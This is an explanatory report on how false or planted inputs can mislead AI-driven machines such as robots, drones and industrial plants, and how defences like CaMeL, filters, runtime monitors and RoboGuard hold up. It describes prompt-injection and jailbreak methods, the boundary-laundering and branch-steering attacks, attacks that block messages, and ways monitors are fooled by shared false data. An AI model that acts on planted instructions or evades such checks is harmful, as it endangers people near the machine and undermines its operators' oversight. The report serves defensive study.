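False news could affect power grids through the models researchers have built to forecast electricity demand. *News and Load* (2023) reports that information from news text improves these forecasts, plausibly because events such as lockdowns change how people use power. In *Can Competition Enhance the Proficiency of Agents Powered by Large Language Models* (2025), language models sort news stories by whether they will affect demand immediately, later that day or in the long term. One story describes a lightning strike on a substation that cut power to part of Sydney. An invented story like this could change a forecast, just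 as a false temperature reading can.

*NSW-EPNews* (2025) tests language models on ten years of electricity prices and news from New South Wales and concludes that current methods are not robust enough to forecast prices from news. If a utility did adopt such a model, a false story would have a physical effect only if the forecast changed a generator schedule, and a person might review that schedule first.

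### Blocked messages at a cloud-controlled plant

An attacker can also mislead a machine by withholding a true message. In a large plant, separate controllers run different stages of the process, and central software passes information between them. Some operators now run that software in the cloud, so the messages cross the public internet in encrypted form. *ICS-Sniper* (Mitra, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who can neither read nor forge these messages can still disrupt the plant by blocking a few of them.

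Suppose a pump in one stage fills a tank in the next. When the tank is full, its inlet valve closes and the pump has to stop soon afterwards, or the pressure could burst the pipe. The pump's controller receives the valve's status through the cloud. If the update showing that the valve has closed doesn't arrive, the controller keeps using the last value it received, which shows the valve as open. That value was genuine and correctly encrypted, but it is out of date, so the pump keeps running.

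Encryption hides what a message contains but not when it was sent or how large it is. Plant controllers send messages in regular patterns that change when the process moves from one step to the next. An attacker who has observed earlier cycles can predict when the important messages will come.

The attacker must first control a router that carries traffic between the plant and the cloud. Mitra and colleagues envision a dishonest employee of an internet provider, or a government with access to one, and cite recently disclosed flaws that let outsiders take over certain routers. This is possible but requires far more than sending a calendar invitation or putting up a sign. The method is also meant for plants that run in repeated cycles and send updates at regular intervals, as many water plants and factories do.

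The team tested it on two laboratory versions of a small water treatment plant in Singapore. One used software controllers and the other real industrial ones, but both simulated the water, pumps and valves. In the software version, one attack delayed the supply of clean water by 15 minutes. Another left a valve open for more than nine minutes too long, which would waste treated water in a real plant, according to UBC Science's *UBC researchers uncover new cyber threat to water and energy networks* (2026). With the real controllers, blocking messages for one minute caused a two-minute delay.

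These effects are modest. No pipes burst in the simulation, and the team didn't report unsafe drinking water. The team also applied its traffic analysis to data from a power-grid testbed, but demonstrated disruption only in the water plant.

The paper reports that no attack set off both types of detector before affecting the plant, but one type may sometimes have raised an alert. An operator who investigated every alert from either type might therefore have detected more attacks than this claim suggests.

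Digital signatures and stronger encryption would not help, because nothing in the messages is forged. One-way network links, which let data leave a plant but not enter it, don't suit a plant whose controllers need replies from the cloud. The researchers suggest disguising the size and timing of messages, although industrial equipment tolerates only limited delay. They also suggest adding a second route for critical messages, so that an attacker would have to control routers on both routes. A plant could also keep its most urgent connections, such as the one between the valve and the pump, on its own local network, where a router outside the plant can't affect them.

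## How can untrusted inputs be kept from giving orders?

The most reliable defense is to split the work between two language models. One reads outside text but has no tools, and the other plans the machine's actions but never sees that text. In benchmark tests, this split has stopped nearly every planted instruction, although the agents completed fewer of their ordinary tasks. In weaker methods, a single model both reads and acts, and developers try to teach it which text to obey.

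### Marking text and ranking instructions

The simplest defences change only how outside text reaches the model. *Spotlighting* marks or encodes the text so the model can recognise its source, and *sandwich prompting* repeats the user's task after it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods often fit easily into existing agents but can't guarantee protection, because they rely on what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues found that labels hardly affected how a model registered a passage, which may explain why. Written instructions can also have side effects. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) found that the instructions it tested against false spoken alerts also changed how robots responded to real hazards.

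Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come first, then the user's request, and text from a tool has no authority. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to teach them to resist planted instructions and still finish legitimate work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training raised the share of indirect attacks its model resisted from 96.23% to 99.79%.

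The table shows attack success rates from 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The GPT-5.6 rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.94% |
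| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with extra safeguards) |

The Opus figures probably overstate the weakness of Anthropic's current models. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. Still, the success rate in the Opus tests depended heavily on what the agent was doing and how often the attacker could try. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual rate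 was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some cases must have resisted every attempt while others failed quickly.

A printed sign stays in place, so every robot that passes it gives the attacker another try. Even at Astra's 0.21% attack success rate, 200 independent attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once.

Astra's rate is also weak evidence about robots, because OpenAI tested the model against the kind of automated attacker used in its training. The same model carried out most of the planted instructions in Sun and Zhang's robot-arm tests, where the attacks looked like part of the job.

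### Filters that look for injections

A filter inspects outside text before the model acts on it. Some filters block suspicious text, and others remove the planted instructions and pass on the rest. DataFilter, a separately trained model, is of the second kind. It receives the user's request along with the outside text so that it can identify which parts the task needs. Many filters have failed adaptive tests, in which attackers revise their text after each failed attempt.

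Dorzhiev built a two-stage filter for *RIPA*'s simulated robot, which reads text on objects and drives to one of two zones. The first stage looks for listed words and patterns. It passes text that seems clean, immediately blocks any text that names both zones, and sends other suspicious text to a second language model. That model labels the text safe or malicious, and the filter blocks the text if an error occurs.

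The filter stopped all the attacks it had been written to recognise. Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each version 30 times. The filter blocked 14 of the versions, and the planner ignored three that the filter let through. The other two succeeded in 58 of their 60 attempts, so an attacker who could try several versions would do much better than the overall success rate of 10.2% (58 of 570) suggests. The second stage made no difference to the attacks that succeeded, because the first stage had passed them all as clean.

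Much of the blocking came from the rule that rejects text naming both zones, which might not suit a working robot. The rule would reject a legitimate label with an instruction to take a box from zone A to zone B. Dorzhiev found no false alarms in 20 harmless commands, but each of those named only one zone. Even for such commands, a sample of 20 is small enough that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

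Dorzhiev's filter also does not protect against false distance readings, because the robot's readings bypass it and go directly into the planner's standing instructions.

### Separating the reader from the planner

A more reliable design doesn't need to recognise the attack. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined one. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it handles outside text only by name, without reading it. The quarantined model reads the text and summarises it or picks out a detail. A planted instruction may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools to carry it out.

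The invitation attack on Gemini worked because the orchestrator, which could start the home agent, also read the meeting titles. In Willison's design, the orchestrator would have had the titles displayed to the user without reading them itself.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system. It runs a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out every step of the task.
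2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see what they return.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns the value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Anything the program calculates from that value inherits the record.
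5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to someone who has no right to read it. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user, as TechSpot explains.

The first three steps provide *control-flow integrity*, which means only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions the program can take. Outside text can influence which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. The last two steps address cases where the program is sound but an attacker supplies one of its values, such as the address an email is sent to.

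These guarantees also depend on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that several features of Python make it hard to analyse where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which an orchestrator delegates work to specialists. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents handle email, banking, chat and travel while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. Across five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

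Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and from 24.6% to 0.4%. The other three were at 2.1% or less without CaMeL, and GPT-5.5 was at zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, since adaptive human testers have succeeded against every leading model they tried. CaMeL's advantage over a well-trained model is therefore probably larger against a persistent attacker than these averages suggest.

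Every attack that still succeeded had moved from one agent to another. For example, an orchestrator might ask a database agent for records, summarise them and ask a messaging agent to send the summary. Each agent has its own CaMeL protection, but the messaging agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so it treats an order hidden in the summary as part of the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that it can happen in practically any team of two or more agents if one reads untrusted data and agents can include what they have read in requests to each other.

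Their solution gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instruction channel. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models. The same approach might have helped the simulated kitchen robots that shared a planner and followed a notice only one of them had seen, but nobody appears to have tried it on robots.

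The share of tasks that CaMeL completes varies widely between tests. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack, while the competing system completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents an alternative, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its security policies switched on.

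Competitors have little incentive to tune CaMeL carefully, so these low scores may overstate how much it reduces task completion. Its performance depends on the setup. The privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns. In their tests on a second benchmark of professional work, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, even without security policies. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which suggests it will shrink as models get better at planning ahead.

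Better planning can't recover every lost task, though. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites another team's observation that many AgentDojo tasks require information to flow in ways that no secure policy would allow. That team suggests asking the user to confirm such steps. This restores some of the tasks but again relies on approval prompts, which protect people only if they read them.

### The inspection drone with a separate reader

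Suppose the operator of the inspection drone asks it to fly if the wind is below 10 m/s. The planner hasn't seen the weather page, so it writes this plan:

1. Fetch the page.
2. Ask the reader for the wind speed and the time of the measurement.
3. If the reply isn't a plausible number and a time within the past hour, stay on the ground.
4. If the number is below 10, take off. Otherwise, wait.

The true wind is 14 m/s, and someone has added an order to the page telling the drone to fly anyway. The reader can return only a wind speed and a timestamp, so the order can't reach the planner. The page also can't send the drone to a different site, because no branch of the plan goes there.

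The order could still do harm if it told the reader which number to report. A language model that followed the order might return 6 instead of 14, and the drone would take off based on a false wind speed. For a single wind speed, the operator can avoid this by replacing the language model with a short script that takes the number from a fixed place in a weather service's data. A language model is worth the risk only when the information comes in a form that a script can't handle.

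Neither kind of reader helps if the page itself gives the wind as 6 m/s. Separation preserves instruction integrity but leaves fact integrity open.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack *branch steering*, because the attacker chooses among branches that the planner has already written. Restricting the reader's answers further doesn't prevent it. Willison describes a design in which each model that reads an untrusted file may answer only yes or no. If the drone's reader could report only whether the wind was below 10 m/s, a false yes would launch the drone, just as a false reading of 6 m/s would.

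The plan does limit the damage, because the page can at worst make the drone fly when it should wait or wait when it should fly. An operator can prepare for those two errors far more easily than for whatever a planner might do after reading a stranger's instructions. A false value also expires after an hour if it is time-stamped, unlike the false note in a planner's memory described earlier.

### Permissions that depend on the source

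Machines can also restrict which information may affect which action. A source-based permission, for example, could let only values from the manufacturer's own file change a robot arm's joint limits, so the false limit in Sun and Zhang's email would have had no effect. CaMeL's interpreter could enforce this rule because the number would still be labeled as coming from an email.

This rule protects against some false facts as well as false orders, but only when the attacker uses a source that the operator hasn't chosen for that kind of information. It can't protect the drone from a false wind speed on the page the operator chose for wind speeds.

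The machine also has to verify the source. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, the printed notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety authority were among the most effective, so the machine should not trust what a text says about its own source. A digital signature is better evidence. An operator can also keep an *allow-list* of the only feeds the machine may use. If the drone accepts wind speeds only from one weather service and checks the service's signature, an attacker can no longer succeed by editing a public web page and would have to corrupt the service or the measurements it uses.

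Messages inside a robot can be authenticated too. Many robots run on ROS 2, open-source software that passes messages between their components. Dorzhiev notes that ROS 2's authentication would have stopped him from publishing false lidar readings, but that most installations leave it off. Authentication wouldn't stop someone from using a laser to make the lidar itself produce false readings.

Keeping track of sources gets harder when information passes through several components, or when a planner rewords it before saving it. Liu and colleagues list the origin of information and the authority it should carry among the field's open problems. They found that defences concentrate on checking actions as they happen, with much less attention paid to long-term memory, retrieved documents and robots' internal networks.

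### A guarded system for roadside equipment

*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) combines several of these defences for language models that summarise traffic messages and advise operators. Its design, Guarded-V2X, is aimed at attacks that digital signatures cannot stop, since an approved sender can validly sign a message that contains a planted instruction.

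Each message first goes through a word filter and a small classifier that flags unsafe requests. The main model can retrieve only signed documents and has to answer in a fixed format. A panel of judges then votes on the proposed action. The judges receive the action type, a risk score and the tool name, but none of the original text, so a planted instruction can't reach them directly. The main model still reads the incoming message, so an attacker can fool it, but the fixed format limits what it can then request.

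Guarded-V2X blocked all 500 attacks that split an instruction across two messages. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless inputs. The defences took no more than 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases, within the team's limit of 150.

It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the defences, because the paper contradicts itself about how vulnerable the models were without them. In one place it reports that 3 of the 500 attacks succeeded on each unprotected model. Elsewhere, it implies a rate of more than a third for one of those models on the same test. If the lower figure is right, the improvement from three successes to none could easily be luck. If the protected and unprotected systems were equally vulnerable and three attacks succeeded in total, all three would be against the unprotected system about one time in eight.

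The layers may also protect less in combination than they appear to, because wording that fools the filter may also make the classifier and the main model more likely to fail. An attack with a 10% chance of passing each of three layers has a 0.1% chance of passing all three if the layers fail independently, but a higher chance if they tend to fail together. Dewangan and Msahli acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that their mostly simulated messages can't represent everything a real roadside unit would receive, and they exclude braking and collision avoidance, which need faster responses. Guarded-V2X is a defence for advice given to people and software, and nobody has yet shown that it can protect a vehicle's controls.

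### Connections that carry data one way

An industrial plant can remove the route for outside orders altogether by sending its data out through a one-way link, or *data diode*. The link typically has an optical transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so data can leave the plant's control network but nothing can return along it. An outside AI service could study the data and warn an engineer that a pump is wearing out, but it couldn't switch the pump off.

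An outward one-way link blocks all incoming data, so unlike the other defences here, it stops false facts as well as false orders. But a plant that needs a weather forecast or electricity prices has to let them in some other way, and an engineer who acts on bad advice from the AI service still brings the error into the plant.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and the UK, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies favour designs in which the plant sends an AI system the data it needs, directly or through an intermediary, without giving the system a permanent connection into the control network. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions,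 and say that people should remain responsible for those decisions.

That advice is sound for a plant, where engineers can list the necessary connections in advance, but less useful for a delivery robot, which has to take in information from its surroundings continually.

### Whether strict separation leaves a robot useful

Companies put language models in robots so that the robots can handle situations nobody planned for. A planner that never sees the robot's surroundings loses much of that ability. If someone tells a household robot to follow the recipe on the counter, for example, the planner can't list the steps in advance because they appear only in the recipe, which is outside text. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of dual-model designs.

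They also provide the best available evidence of the drawbacks of separating planning from untrusted input, from agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so its plans must cover whatever might happen, such as a pop-up or a failed click. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the separation. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, apparently because the planning method gave them a structure they lacked.

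Even the 57% may be optimistic for a robot. Foerster and colleagues used a score that can count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, but a robot that drops a glass can't try again. A kitchen also varies more than a computer screen.

Security policies are also harder to write for robots. An interpreter can identify what sending an email does, but Foerster and colleagues point out that a click may log in or delete data, depending on what is under the pointer. Similarly, whether closing a gripper is safe depends on what is between the fingers, and the interpreter would have to determine that from camera images that an attacker may have manipulated.

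Vision-language-action models are harder to protect because they may have no separate plan to shield from untrusted inputs. A manufacturer could add a protected planner to choose the model's tasks, but the model would still process any signs in its camera images, and these could affect how it carries out those tasks.

So the objection is strong for general-purpose robots in homes and streets, but much weaker for machines with a fixed job. The inspection drone needs only a wind speed, a position and a battery level, so it loses nothing if it can't take advice from a web page. Many industrial machines are more like the drone than the household robot.

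For the machines in between, a manufacturer could make the separation stricter where more harm is possible. The household robot might take the sequence of steps from a recipe but need its owner's approval to turn on the stove, and it might refuse to change its speed limits whatever it reads. A separate check on the robot's actions would enforce some of those limits better.

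## Can a separate check stop a dangerous action when the inputs are false?

A separate check can stop a dangerous action, whatever led the planner to choose it, if the check has its own accurate information. In simulated tests with malicious users, one such check cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 92.3% to 2.3%, but the robot's map of its surroundings was accurate throughout. If the map is forged and the check relies on it, the check will tend to approve the dangerous action because it has the same false information as the planner.

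A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that examines each action just before it happens and can allow, change or refuse it. Its job is much narrower than the planner's, so engineers can keep it simple enough to test thoroughly, and sometimes to verify mathematically. The planner can then be as complicated as the job requires, and nobody has to prove anything about it. For instance, a monitor that caps an arm's speed works equally well whether the unsafe command came from a planted email, a misread sign or an ordinary bug.

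### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have used this division of labour since the 1990s in an arrangement called *Simplex*. A capable but unproven controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A second controller is simpler and usually less efficient, but its designers have verified that it can keep the machine safe if it takes over in any state within a known region. A switch monitors the machine's state and gives control to the simpler controller before the machine leaves that region.

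The switch has to act early enough. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed $v$, its brakes take a time $\tau$ to act, and they then slow it at a rate $b$. It needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 10 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking, the second term is 10 metres. A half-second delay adds another 5. If the switch waits until an obstacle is 12 metres away, the simple controller will brake perfectly and still hit it at about 5.5 m/s.

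### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the planner's commands completely once it switches. A *control barrier function* lets a monitor change them only as much as safety requires. The engineer writes a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is zero or more in every state that counts as safe. The states where $h(x) \ge 0$ make up the *safe set*. The monitor then allows a command only if

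$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Well inside the safe set, $h$ is large and the machine may move towards the edge quickly. The limit tightens as $h$ shrinks, and at the edge $h$ may not fall at all. It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a machine that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition never leaves it.

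For the braking vehicle, $h$ can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. If a stationary obstacle is 20 metres away and the stopping distance is 15 metres, $h$ is 5 metres. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, $h$ may fall by at most 5 metres per second. At a steady 10 m/s, $h$ would fall by 10 metres per second, so the monitor overrides the planner and makes the vehicle brake at 2 m/s² or more.

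This guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. On ice, the brakes may not deliver the 5 m/s² that the model assumes. The state $x$ also has to be right. Engineers can allow for ordinary measurement error, for example by subtracting half a metre from every distance if the lidar is never wrong by more than that. This margin doesn't protect against an attacker who hides an obstacle from the lidar. If the lidar then reports that the nearest object is 50 metres away, the monitor correctly calculates $h$ as 35 metres from that false distance and lets the vehicle drive on at full speed.

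### Checking the plans of language-model robots

"Do not harm anyone" is harder to write as a formula than a stopping distance, because whether an action is harmful depends on what is nearby. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a language model for rules like this. Their system, RoboGuard, starts from a few safety rules that a designer writes in plain English.

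In the first stage, a language model turns the rules and the robot's current map into precise constraints, such as a ban on entering the area where a person is standing. The model never receives the user's messages, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it. In the second stage, conventional software checks the planner's proposed actions against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies them all.

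Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always follows the constraints it receives, but nothing guarantees that the first stage writes the right ones. The failures arose in the first stage. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be used as a weapon.

The tests used a planner based on GPT-4o and covered seven kinds of harm, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. Every attack had 210 trials, with ten wordings of each request and three simulated environments.

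| Attack | Success rate without RoboGuard | Success rate with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a template that bypasses safety training | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated search for a wording that works (RoboPAIR) | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same search with a view of RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

With RoboGuard on, the robot still completed all of its safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on, and the robot again completed all ten safe tasks. These samples are small, so the true attack success rate on the real robot could be as high as 10%, and RoboGuard's true rate of blocking safe tasks could be as high as 31%. The safe tasks were also easy to tell from harmful ones, since they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas.

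Much of the protection depends on how well the language model reasons. Without step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and it reached 25.7% when the model's answers were also made more random. The proof about the second stage held in every case.

These were attacks by the robot's own user, which is a different threat from a false feed. RoboGuard would probably also stop many plans that came from a planted email or sign, because it checks the plan regardless of the reason for it. The team did not test that.

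*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) relies on a language model for the whole judgement. It removes from the description of the robot's surroundings every object that the plan doesn't involve. It then judges the plan one action at a time, updating the description after each. This is meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps. For example, a robot might pour detergent into a glass and, half a dozen steps later, pour the contents of that glass into a coffee maker. Each action may be harmless by itself, but together they can poison someone.

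To test PROTEA, the team took ordinary household plans from a simulator called VirtualHome and inserted harmful steps into some of them. The team did not attack any planner with hidden trigger words or false information, so the test shows how well PROTEA recognises a bad plan once one exists. The table gives two measures for three of the six models used as judges, first when the model read the whole plan at once and then with PROTEA.

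| Judge | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | Rejected plans that were harmful: whole plan | Rejected plans that were harmful: PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

Altaweel and colleagues did not measure how often a robot acted unsafely with and without the check. But a robot with no check would attempt every harmful plan, so a check that caught 94% of them would let 6% through.

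With these three models, PROTEA caught almost no more harmful plans than the simpler method and raised many more false alarms. Judging each step separately led the models to flag harmless ones, such as walking towards a bin. If the test set held equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini would have rejected 7% of the harmless ones when it read the whole plan and about 43% with PROTEA, a rate few owners of a household robot would tolerate.

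PROTEA was more useful with the other three models, which were less accurate without it. When given whole plans, Llama 3.3 caught 79% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 53% and Phi-4 51%. Removing the irrelevant objects raised those rates by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and judging step by step raised them further. A check that helps one model can make another worse, so a manufacturer that changes the model inside its monitor needs to test the monitor again.

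The judges found the loss of important belongings hardest to spot. In one such plan, which the team ran on a real robot arm, the arm threw away a container of medicine. The run demonstrated the harm but did not show PROTEA preventing it. Throwing something away is normal household work, and a list of objects and positions doesn't show whether anyone still needs the medicine.

Language-model checks like these suit plans better than split-second control. If a check takes two seconds, a vehicle at 10 m/s covers 20 metres, which is more than its stopping distance in the earlier example. A robot could use a language model to review each plan and a simple formula to limit each movement.

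### When the monitor believes the same false report

RoboGuard and PROTEA both take the description of the robot's surroundings as given. In one of RoboGuard's real-world trials, the planner was instructed to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for that constraint.

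Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures, and say that the remedy must protect the robot's perception. PROTEA has the same limitation. If the description listed the detergent as water, PROTEA would judge the action as filling a coffee maker with water. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the 61 defence records cluster around actions and execution, while protecting the integrity of the machine's information about the world has received comparatively little study. Many of these late checks depend on that information being accurate.

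A separate check cannot catch a false input if it relies on the same source. The inspection drone described earlier has a wind limit of 10 m/s, and its weather page gives the wind as 6 m/s when the true figure is 14. Suppose the operator adds a monitor that refuses take-off in any wind of 10 m/s or more. If the monitor gets its figure from the same page, it will agree with the planner. Downloading the page again, or consulting a second website that republishes the same service's data, gives the operator no new evidence about the wind.

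The drone could expose a false wind report by estimating the wind itself. It could rise two metres and hover, using a downward camera to hold its place. To stay there it has to lean into the wind, and the force of the wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a 14 m/s wind pushes about 5.4 times as hard as a 6 m/s wind. A drone that leans 4 degrees at 6 m/s would lean about 21 degrees at 14 m/s. Someone who has only edited a web page can't change the tilt, so the monitor could detect the difference and land the drone within seconds.

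A crude instrument would give only a rough estimate, but that is enough for the monitor to detect that 6 m/s cannot be right. A calm reading at two metres wouldn't prove that the flight was safe, because wind tends to be stronger higher up.

A sound fallback can also fail if the monitor that triggers it has the wrong wind speed. On the downwind flight described earlier, the drone travels out at 29 m/s but returns at only 1 m/s. Suppose it has 15 minutes of battery, and a Simplex switch is supposed to turn it back while it can still get home. The switch has to act after 30 seconds, when the drone is 870 metres away. If it takes its wind speed from the forged page, it calculates a return speed of 9 m/s and waits about three and a half minutes, by which time the drone is 6.2 km away. The return would then take an hour and three quarters with 11 minutes of battery left, so no return controller,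 however carefully verified, could bring the drone home.

### Asking a person

A person can serve as the separate check, and may know things that the machine doesn't. The drone's operator can judge the wind by looking at the trees. But an approval prompt that shows only "Wind 6 m/s. Take off?" repeats the false report and encourages the operator to approve. Showing the source of the figure and the drone's own estimate would give the operator a reason to refuse.

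Confirmation also takes time. A vehicle at 10 m/s travels 30 metres while someone spends three seconds reading a request, so confirmation suits decisions that can wait, such as taking off, opening a valve or raising a speed limit. It works best when requests are rare. If a household robot asked for confirmation 40 times a day, and one request in 10,000 was dangerous, its owner would on average approve harmless requests for about eight months before meeting a dangerous one, and by then might not be reading the requests.

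The approval also has to come from a person. In the ArmedAgent attack described earlier, the robot arm itself gives the approval by pressing Enter. Sun and Zhang don't report this case separately from the other injections, so its success rate is unknown. The weakness is still in the design. Requiring approval through something the robot can't operate, such as the owner's fingerprint on a phone or a key switch beyond the arm's reach, would fix it more directly than training the model better.

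A manufacturer also cannot rely on the model to decide when to ask, because no model in the ArmedAgent runs ever asked. A monitor outside the model would have to require the model to ask.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A monitor that blocks an action needs a safe alternative. A drone on its landing pad can stay there, but stopping can be dangerous for other machines. An arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, and a pump that supplies cooling water may have to keep running, while one feeding a blocked pipe has to stop. Simplex switches to a fallback controller, but the designers have to decide in advance what that controller will do in each situation. They should also choose a fallback that works without the suspect information. If a car's satellite position is suspect, for example, the car shouldn't use it to find somewhere to pull over.

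A monitor that stops the machine too readily gives attackers another way to halt it, like the false spoken alerts that halted robots, and its false alarms interrupt work even when nobody is attacking. Slowing down is often a better first response. If the vehicle in the braking example slows from 10 m/s to 5 m/s while it checks a doubtful obstacle, its stopping distance falls from 15 metres to 5, and it avoids stopping in traffic.

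European law already accounts for the danger that stopping a machine can create. The new EU Machinery Regulation, as published by the Council of the EU, requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, the stop must also trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. The regulation exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also requires that losing a network connection not lead to a hazardous situation, which matters for any robot whose planner or monitor runs in a distant data centre.

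### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The regulation, formally Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Some documents give January 14, the date in the original text before the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* corrected it. The regulation covers autonomous mobile robots as well as conventional machinery, but not motor vehicles.

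The Council of the EU text requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The machine must keep evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. Where appropriate to the risks, its control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

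Another provision is relevant to the robot arm whose joint limits an email could change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also keep to its defined task and movement space. A manufacturer that let a language model edit safety-critical limits would struggle to meet these requirements.

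The regulation protects the monitor more clearly than the information the monitor reads. If a genuine weather service supplies a false wind speed over a secure connection, the manufacturer could argue that nobody corrupted the machine's data. The duty to withstand foreseeable attacks may cover that case, but this depends largely on what "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" mean in practice. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they have been late. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, last updated in March 2026, lists prEN 50742, the planned standard on protection against corruption, among the documents manufacturers were still waiting for.

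Manufacturers have used that delay to argue for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), written on behalf of machine-tool makers and other industry groups, asks the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027, when a separate EU law on the security of digital products takes full effect. IBF Solutions reports that the European Trade Union Confederation objected to an earlier version of the request, arguing that hazards from remote access were not new and that companies that had not already prepared would not do so with more time.

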